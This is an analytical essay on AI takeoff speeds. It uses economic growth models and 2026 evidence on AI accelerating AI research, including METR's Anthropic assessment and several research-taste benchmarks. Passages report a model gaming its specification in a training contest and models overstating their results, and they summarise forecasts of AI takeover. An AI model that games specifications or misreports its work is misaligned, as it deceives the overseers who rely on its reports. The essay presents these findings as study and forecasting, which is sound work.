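The simplest version of the formula is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains, because some steps in a program have to wait for others. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by this much:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

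Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.998 times as fast. Even if AI makes the thinking a million times as fast, the project still goes slightly less than twice as fast, because the experiments take as long as before.

Real teams can often trade one input for another, for instance by planning more carefully and running fewer experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, which gives the output that any mixture of inputs will yield. A common one is:

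Y = [aI^r + (1 − a)B^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, I is intelligence, B is everything else, and a is the weight of intelligence in the mixture. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which says how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Let a be 0.5, start with I and B both at 1, and then increase I alone:

| Elasticity | r | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence | Output with a million times the intelligence | Ceiling |
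|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

(At an elasticity of 1, the exponent 1/r has no value, so economists use the limit of the formula, which is I^a × B^(1 − a).)

With an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1) and B set to 1, the production function becomes 1/((1 − a) + a/I), which is Amdahl's law with a in place of p and I in place of s. An elasticity of zero is even more pessimistic, because the scarcer input alone determines output and extra intelligence adds nothing.

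AI 2027 estimates that 900 times as much labour would make AI research 25 times as fast. The same formula gives this result with an elasticity of 1 if a is about 0.47. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in labour would not quite double the pace.

The formula also separates the two versions of the intelligence premise. The weak premise, that more intelligence would currently help more than anything else, holds if a is above 0.5, whatever the elasticity. The strong premise, that enough intelligence makes up for any shortage, holds only if the elasticity is 1 or more.

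Showing that the elasticity is below 1 refutes the strong premise, but it does not show that progress will be slow, because the ceiling this guarantees may be very high. When a is 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slowest tasks "weak links" because these tasks keep total output finite even when everything else is in unlimited supply. With an elasticity of 0.5, they calculate that infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of GDP, would make the economy only about 2% larger. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would make it 50% larger. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. A 50% gain spread over a decade would still add about four percentage points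 to annual growth, which is a startling increase by ordinary standards, even if it counts as a slow forecast in this debate.

Nobody knows the right elasticity for a thousandfold increase in intelligence, because nobody has observed such an increase. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, but it comes from past data in which people did all the hardest thinking. The elasticity probably also differs between activities. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the same function to AI research alone, with computing power and cognitive labour as the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that the boost AI gives to its own research may shrink as compute or data runs short.

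### Can intelligence increase everything else?

The calculations so far hold B at 1, and many forecasters reject that assumption. A superintelligence could redesign a process so that it needs fewer experiments, or build robots to run more of them. With an elasticity of 0.5, 1,000 times as much intelligence and a tenfold increase in B together raise output almost 20-fold. If B instead increases 153-fold, output rises about 266-fold, as much as it would with an elasticity of 2 and B fixed at 1. A forecaster can therefore accept Amdahl's law for any fixed process and still expect a rapid transformation.

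Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task was holding them up. Coey also suggests adding "digital labor", a stock of AI workers that grows with investment, because slow-growing human labour is the main drag in the existing model. He admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

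Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever tasks growth requires, including general physical work. It interprets the slower of Jones's forecasts to mean that machines will not match people at general labour until the 2040s or later, and it attributes almost all of the disagreement about growth to this gap in dates. Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this explanation, since growth in it explodes once machines take over the last weak links. That happens around 2060 in the faster of their two simulations.

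This makes the disagreement much more concrete, although 2030 is only one blogger's guess. But B includes very different things. Robots could build laboratories, power stations and more robots, so intelligence might multiply those many times over, but robots can't supply a neighbour's consent or a ten-year safety record. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers than software, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but it expects AI to help with the bureaucracy as well as the engineering.

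### A limit set by experiments

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), a paper from November, derives an upper limit on how much a superintelligence could gain by choosing its experiments better. Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer and at the University of Tartu, treats intelligence as skill at picking which hypothesis to test next.

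In his model, an agent with skill β finds the best available hypothesis with probability β. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability q, the share of hypotheses that would work. Its chance of success at each step is therefore β + (1 − β)q. The speed-up from using a cleverer agent is that agent's chance of success divided by the other agent's.

When good hypotheses are very rare, q is close to zero and the speed-up approaches the ratio of the two values of β. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a perfect one a β of 1. The perfect agent can therefore be at most ten times as fast, since ordinary agents already choose correctly one time in ten.

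Luuk then ran simulations with agents of different skill. A superintelligent agent with a β of 0.9 was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one; its ceiling was nine. The advantage was smallest when nearly every hypothesis was worth testing, because even an agent that chose poorly did well. It was largest in a simulated physical world where most ideas failed and each test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital world.

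Superior intelligence brings a large speed-up only where most ideas fail, but in the physical world people usually have to run slow experiments to find out which ones fail. Luuk calls this the fast-takeoff dilemma. A 90-year project that went nine times faster would still take ten years.

Steps that need authorisation cut a clever agent's advantage further. In the digital world, adding ten such steps reduced it from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The delays slow a clever agent proportionally more because it loses so little time to anything else.

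The limit of ten follows from the assumption that people choose well one time in ten, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If people chose well one time in a thousand, the limit would be a thousand. In the simulations, the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as one that chose almost at random. Human success rates surely differ between work in a mature branch of engineering and research on a disease nobody understands.

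Luuk also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever runs it. Amodei hopes that tests will become faster, for example by using biomarkers of ageing. In the formula, Luuk holds part of B fixed, while Amodei expects it to increase.

The minimum time for testing is a more reliable result than the ratio, for the same reason that Amodei doubts a century of biology could fit into one year. Luuk accepts that this minimum protects people much less in purely digital settings, where an AI can test its ideas at computer speed. He therefore wants important digital actions to require a physical key or approval from several people.

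### How many years of progress in one year?

Arguments about elasticities are hard to settle by observation. In February, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a more practical measure in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. She starts with the average pace of progress over roughly the past 20 years in fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace those fields would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028.

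Cotra describes three answers:

- *Fast takeoff.* Automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then the AI takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries.
- *"Slow" takeoff.* AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines also do the physical work of making chips, power and robots. The world becomes unrecognisable within years, and physical signs appear before AI automates all of science.
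- *No takeoff.* Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely prevents a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

If Y in the production function is the pace of physical technology, the three results for a thousandfold increase in intelligence roughly match these answers. An output of 266 means more than two centuries of progress in a year, 32 means about a generation of progress, and 2 means two years of progress. Amodei's compressed century is about ten years of progress in biology per calendar year.

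Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction have come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) quite soon, but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. She adds that the people with the shortest timelines often define AGI less strictly, which makes the takeoffs they predict look longer.

If a six-month lead in AI puts a country centuries ahead in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else. Delay would also be more valuable in that case, because an extra year or two would let people adjust to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives.

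The yardstick supposes that AI automates all scientific thinking in 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that starting point before they got to Cotra's third answer, because the point they dispute most is whether a laboratory could build such an AI without long experience of the real world.

Cotra leans towards a fast timeline. According to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, she expects AI to beat the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely by the early 2030s, and thinks machines could take over physical work a year or two later. She finished third in a contest to forecast AI capabilities over 2025, which makes her forecast for remote work more credible but is little evidence for her forecast for physical work.

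### Alexander's estimates, and AI that installs itself

Scott Alexander published his own probabilities in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long various other things will take after that:

| What happens after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
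|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century of progress in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

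In most of the futures Alexander imagines, superhuman AI exists before ordinary AI has finished spreading through offices. His timeline is still much slower than the one in the scenario he helped write, in which superintelligence arrives nine months after AI overtakes the best human coders. His ranges are wide partly because the elasticity is unknown. He says nobody knows how AI research behaves when talent is far more plentiful than compute, and that it could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

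Alexander bases his ten-year estimate for diffusion on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster by nearly every measure.

Alexander expects AI to spread faster mainly because, unlike an electric motor, it can manage its own diffusion. A company could sign a contract today, and the AI would start connecting itself to the firm's systems tomorrow. He thinks this becomes the main consideration once AI is superintelligent.

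The time this saves depends, as in Amdahl's law, on how much of the delay comes from a lack of expertise. Suppose a hospital would need ten years to adopt AI, with eight for technical work and training and two for approvals. An AI that made the technical work and training instant would cut the total to two years, or to eight if the proportions were reversed. Somebody at the hospital still has to sign the contract, give access to patient records and take responsibility for mistakes.

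Alexander accepts much of this. He attributes almost all of the chance of a delay beyond ten years to regulation. But he expects AI to succeed first in jobs that need no government approval, and he expects that record to persuade regulators to allow it elsewhere. He notes that even Waymo's driverless cars have faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. That is encouraging for software that gives advice, but success at drafting contracts may not persuade a regulator to let AI perform surgery.

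Slow diffusion could also hold back invention. Alexander points out that new technology often comes from many people tinkering with what already exists. If each generation of technology takes more than a year to spread, nobody can get through a hundred generations in one year, however clever they are. But he also notes that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC, so the pace can rise by orders of magnitude, though that rise took six thousand years.

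In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and economic output goes "vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The scenario assumes no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

On this same timeline, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs beyond human control will want to eliminate humanity and a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it.

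### Signs that could tell the forecasts apart

A sign helps distinguish the camps if they expect it at different times or if only one of them expects it. High test scores are not useful for this, because both sides of the joint statement in Asterisk thought AI might match experts on all the leading companies' tests by 2027 or 2028.

Early adoption figures also do little to show which view is right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that rapid uptake without a visible effect on the economy fits both views, because it could reflect slow integration or the early years of a technology that later transforms everything. They suggest watching the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If it passes 50%, they say, people who expect long timelines should revise their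 assumptions.

Testing the predictions against economic growth will take longer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's view that capabilities will keep rising very rapidly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Under a well-known definition of slow takeoff, which Sarma and colleagues take from Paul Christiano, world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be clearly inconsistent with AI being a normal technology.

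The wording of a question can change these dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone also requires deployment. But respondents were told to judge feasibility rather than adoption, so the 69-year gap is probably due more to how the questions were framed than to deployment.

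Catastrophe and growth follow different timetables. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to damage only one of them. In the production function, if an attack destroys 90% of B and leaves intelligence at 1, output falls by 57% when the elasticity is 2 but by 82% when it is 0.5. The low elasticity that prevents explosive growth also makes an economy fragile. If pragmatists are right about bottlenecks, they therefore have more reason to worry about an AI that can break into a bank or a virology laboratory.

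The three camps disagree more sharply about policy than about forecasts. The production function allows any elasticity between 0.5 and 2, and so many intermediate positions, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a middle ground between its view and AI 2027 is hard to find. In the table below, the accelerationist column is based on Amodei and Andreessen, and the doomer column mainly on AI 2027 and its authors. The pragmatist column combines the views of Narayanan and Kapoor with those of economists and others who emphasise bottlenecks.

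| Topic | Accelerationist | Doomer | Pragmatist | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, perhaps as early as 2026 (Amodei) | Superintelligence in 2027 (Kokotajlo's view in November 2026) | Rapid gains in tests, but people still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | AI does more than half of AI research by itself (Sarma and colleagues; no date) |
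| Physical technology | About ten years of biology per calendar year | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | Change over decades | Robots match people at general labour: about 2030 (Bayesian Investor), or the 2040s or later (its reading of Jones) |
| Growth | 20% a year in developing countries, as a "dream scenario" | A robot economy that doubles in about a year | Modest effects for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, on Jones) | World output doubles in four years; output goes "vertical" in the late 2030s or early 2040s (Alexander) |
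| Jobs | No dated forecast | AI able to replace human researchers in 2027, and most other workers soon after | Work shifts towards directing and checking AI | AI does more than half of all jobs: late 2030s (Alexander) |
| Medicine | Cures for most major diseases between 2031 and 2036 | Cures for most diseases by late 2029, before the catastrophe | Trials and institutions set the pace, and reform could quicken it | Cancer death rates fall much faster than the present 2% or so a year (no date) |
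| Routes to catastrophe | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet, possibly between March and September 2027 (Amodei) | AI seizes power and kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Misuse, accidents and attacks on weak links (Jones) | A disaster that frightens people as much as 9/11 did: 50% chance before AI is beyond human control (Alexander) |
| Preferred policy | Fewer restrictions (Andreessen), or a speed limit on frontier AI (Amodei) | An American and Chinese agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040, or a worldwide halt | Stronger institutions, a more resilient society, and limits on what AI can control (Luuk) | America and China agree to a well-designed pause: 40% chance before AI is beyond human control (Alexander) |

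## Can better AI alone speed up AI research?

The intelligence premise is most likely to hold in AI research. An AI company can use its best model to help develop the next one without asking a regulator, persuading a hospital or waiting for cells to grow. If extra intelligence fails to speed up progress there, it is unlikely to do so in medicine or construction. By late 2026, outside investigators had fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. But an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even as researchers use up the easy improvements.

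### The growth condition

An equation that economists commonly use for technological progress gives the condition for this:

g = c × A^(−b) × R^m

A measures how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. It rises as algorithms improve, and g is its growth rate. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent m measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and b measures how quickly further progress gets harder as A increases.

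If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(m − b). Progress therefore accelerates only if m is greater than b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − m) times as long as the one before.

Let b be 0.5, and let the first doubling take a year:

| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until A is about 1,000 times higher |
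|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Progress gets harder at the same rate in all three rows, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. When A doubles, AI supplies twice as much research effort. Keeping up the pace then takes 1.64 times the effort if m is 0.7, but more than three times the effort if m is 0.3.

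The accelerating case is also slower than the word "explosion" suggests, taking nearly six years to reach a thousandfold gain. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives only nine months after the superhuman coder. A takeoff that fast requires m to be well above b or the first doubling to be short. If the first doubling took two months instead of a year, the top row would reach a thousandfold gain in just under a year.

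### When experiments run short of chips

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. "Compute" here means the chips that run experiments.

With those exponents in R and a fixed stock of chips for experiments, doubling the number of artificial researchers no longer doubles research effort. R rises only as A^0.55, so the condition for acceleration becomes 0.55 × m > b. An m of 0.7 now gives 0.385, which is less than 0.5, so each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last. Without the chip limit, each doubling would be faster than the last. The model is also fairly favorable to AI, because its elasticity of substitution of 1 puts no ceiling on what extra researchers can add.

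The loop can speed up again if the artificial researchers become smarter as well as more numerous. If useful labour grows as A^1.5, for example, the exponent rises to about 0.58, which is enough for progress to accelerate. AI could also learn more from each hour of computing by choosing better experiments. If that efficiency rose in proportion to A, it would fully offset the shortage of chips, and the condition would return to m > b.

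There are therefore three things to find out: how much research labour better AI provides, how far that labour can make up for scarce chips, and how much progress the combined effort produces. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, divides the loop in nearly the same way. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he uses this division to interpret the best evidence available, which comes from inside one company.

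### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of about two and a half METR employees. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

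The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

That interval leaves out the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, so the doubling may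 not carry over to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If these numbers are right, AI's help alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

The public cannot check that attribution. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

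METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is the most important finding for the growth condition, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. Readers therefore have a number for the pace but have to take METR's word on whether the pace can keep rising.

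There is some reason to accept this conclusion. The result went against what well-informed people expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic has also largely accepted the conclusion. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed their early warning threshold. In an amended share-offering document of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

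### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled the pace, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.

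Cotra next assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. But faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates roughly ten times the labour in total, and she stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelve times. The two estimates are closer than their reliability would lead one to expect, since Cotra's depends on a string of assumptions and the staff's on impressions of their own work.

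Cotra compares the gain to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would not have the same effect, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

Tadepalli doubts that labour contributed so much. A company whose researchers have ten times as many ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if the stock of experimental chips is fixed, but only twice the labour if the chips grow in proportion. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is under half. A rough calculation supports this. If 55% of the gain that METR credits to AI came from labour and the rest from extra chips, labour's share would be 44% of the total.

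Tadepalli's accounting is the right one for measuring what better AI can do alone. The remainder is still AI's doing in one sense, because Anthropic would have had less use for the chips without AI to design the experiments. But a company can't run more experiments simply by having better ideas for them. It has to buy the chips or take them from something else, such as serving customers. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result favours regulations that limit compute for research.

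Davidson argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strictest bottleneck views. On those views, progress cannot go faster than its slowest-growing input, and the supply of chips had not accelerated. His argument depends on how many chips went to experiments, which Tadepalli disputes. Even if Davidson is right about the doubling, compute could still become the limit later, and he always considered that the most plausible version of the objection. He also mentions algorithms whose benefits appear only in very large models. If much progress depends on those, small experiments will not reveal it.

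Overall, he concludes that METR's report makes full automation of AI research look considerably closer, but makes an explosion after it only moderately more likely. That seems right, because one doubling of the pace does not reveal whether m exceeds b. A company that hands most of its programming to AI gets a large increase in labour, so its progress jumps whatever the exponents are. The jump then fades as ideas become harder to find if b is larger, while the pace keeps rising without another jump if m is larger. A year of data cannot distinguish these cases, but another year or two of measurements like METR's might. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

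### Execution

AI research includes writing code and running experiments, choosing which experiments to run, and inventing new methods. The evidence differs a lot between these kinds of work.

AI is already very good at execution. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a rather vague prompt. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. It used to occupy whole teams. According to the same report, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But those few decisions may well have been the most important ones.

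*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on the whole research process, including execution. The team gave the agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research newsletter, members of the team recorded their predictions before the runs. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human researchers who had studied the questions judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

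Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model and different supporting software and saw the same failures, so a fault in one product is an unlikely explanation. But two questions are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a problem may judge an approach unlike their own too harshly. The agents also used models from mid-2026, which their developers have since replaced.

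Good execution includes reporting results honestly, and AI models have a worse record at this. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 came first among three models, both at the task and at gaming its specification, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. Someone has to check for such tricks, which takes up some of the time that automation saves.

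### Choice of experiments

Skill at choosing experiments matters more to the growth condition than skill at carrying them out, because it gets more research out of scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly. Its eight tasks are open-ended problems like those leading AI companies work on. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

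Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two and an average of three per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as good. Of the 20 models they tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert standard and about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. With so few experts per task, the standard is also well below what the best researcher in the world could achieve.

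Between 2023 and December 2025, this measure doubled every 14 months among the leading models, but since then it has doubled about every three months. In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the skill could rise to at least a thousand times human level. From a score of 2.3, that would take until the end of 2028 at the new rate, or until about the end of 2036 at the old one.

But the same experiment produced a second trend that shows no acceleration. Measured by a model's final score, performance has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true if scores flatten out as a run goes on. If ten times the computing raises a score only slightly, for example, a slightly better model can match an expert with a tenth of the computing and still finish only slightly ahead. AI would then be getting much quicker at matching human experts, while its final scores kept improving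 at the old pace.

The quicker route is still very valuable to a company that is short of chips, and this is the best evidence so far that intelligence can make up for a shortage of something else. But the evidence covers only problems that a person has already chosen and stated.

Models do less well at choosing research problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Humans agreed with the researchers' answers an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that human researchers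 took but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests reward a model for agreeing with people, so a researcher with superhuman judgement could do badly on either. A proposal that nobody published in 2026 might have been a bad idea, or a better one than anybody had. Still, a model that scores 60% probably judges proposals less well than the humans do.

### Invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

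This kind of test is hard to keep up to date. A fair test needs a method that is missing from the model's training data, so the model has to be older than the method, and its successor may be on sale before the results are published. A single method is also a narrow sample of invention. Within those limits, the test clearly shows that the models had the budget and the engineering skill but did not find the idea.

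How much this weakens the loop depends on where progress in AI comes from. If most of it comes from thousands of small refinements, AI that executes well and picks good experiments could speed up nearly all of it, with people still supplying the occasional big idea. If most of it comes from a few inventions, the wait for the next one will limit the rate of progress, however quickly AI exploits the last. Amodei assumes that a few inventions drive most progress in biology. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI progress comes from each source, and the proportions may have changed over time.

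### Diminishing returns or an avalanche?

The futurist Ramez Naam, who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. One way to express this in the growth condition is to make m a fifth to a tenth of b. If b is 0.5, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last.

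*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Each increase in capability yields a smaller speed-up than the one before, and maintaining the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

Naam wrote that at the end of September, and METR's report made his last point out of date less than six weeks later, at least for Anthropic. If he was mistaken, the mistake was hard for an outsider to avoid. Mowshowitz concedes that somebody looking only at public models could have seen a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became plain only with the unreleased models' scores. Naam had said that better data could change the picture and that he might be wrong.

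His other points still hold. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, writing after METR's report, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. By Smith's account, they also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

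If each advance takes more research effort than the last, b is above zero, but the table above includes explosions with b above zero. An explosion depends on whether the supply of research effort grows faster than the effort each advance requires. For most of the history of AI, it could do so only if companies hired more people and bought more chips. AI labour gets cheaper as AI improves, so spending trends from the years of human research are a poor guide to what happens after automation. They are a better guide for chips, which AI cannot yet make cheap.

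The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a break in the trend. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), which Smith quotes at length, Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly like mathematics, where AI has recently done very well. Both fields have many easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to combine ideas from neighbouring areas, and in both a machine can check its answers. Wherever AI can practise for thousands of rounds and check its answers, Patel says, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed.

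In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their productivity in ordinary jobs. But he claims that AI research suits them unusually well.

The comparison with mathematics holds for small experiments. A thousand practice runs of the size used in TasteVal would take 40,000 hours on an H100, which at $2.50 an hour costs $100,000. Any large AI company can afford that many times over. But while a computer can cheaply check whether a proof is valid, a training method that works in a small model may fail in one ten thousand times larger. Finding out costs at least ten thousand times as much, so a company can afford very few rounds of practice. Patel's avalanche should therefore arrive first in the parts of AI research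 where small experiments predict large ones, and it may already have done so, which would fit TasteVal's fast trend and METR's doubling. The large training runs would remain slow and costly, much like clinical trials.

Neither side has shown which exponent is larger. Naam and the two economists have good evidence that progress keeps getting harder, while Patel has a good argument that research labour is about to become far more plentiful. The weak premise fits all of this evidence, because more intelligence clearly speeds up AI research today. Only TasteVal's efficiency trend supports the strong premise, that enough intelligence would make the chip shortage irrelevant, and that trend is less than a year old.

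### Smith's question

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, has grown sceptical that the debate on AI safety should focus on an intelligence explosion. In his preface to Naam's post, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion occurred in 2027.

The growth condition supports him surprisingly well. In the slowest row of the table, where every doubling takes 15% longer than the last, A would still rise nearly 300-fold in fourteen years. Davidson makes a similar point about the nearer future. Even if progress never accelerates by itself, he expects full automation to make it two or three times as fast, and he does not think people could cope with that. A government that prepares for powerful AI only if it believes in an explosion will be unprepared for either of these outcomes.

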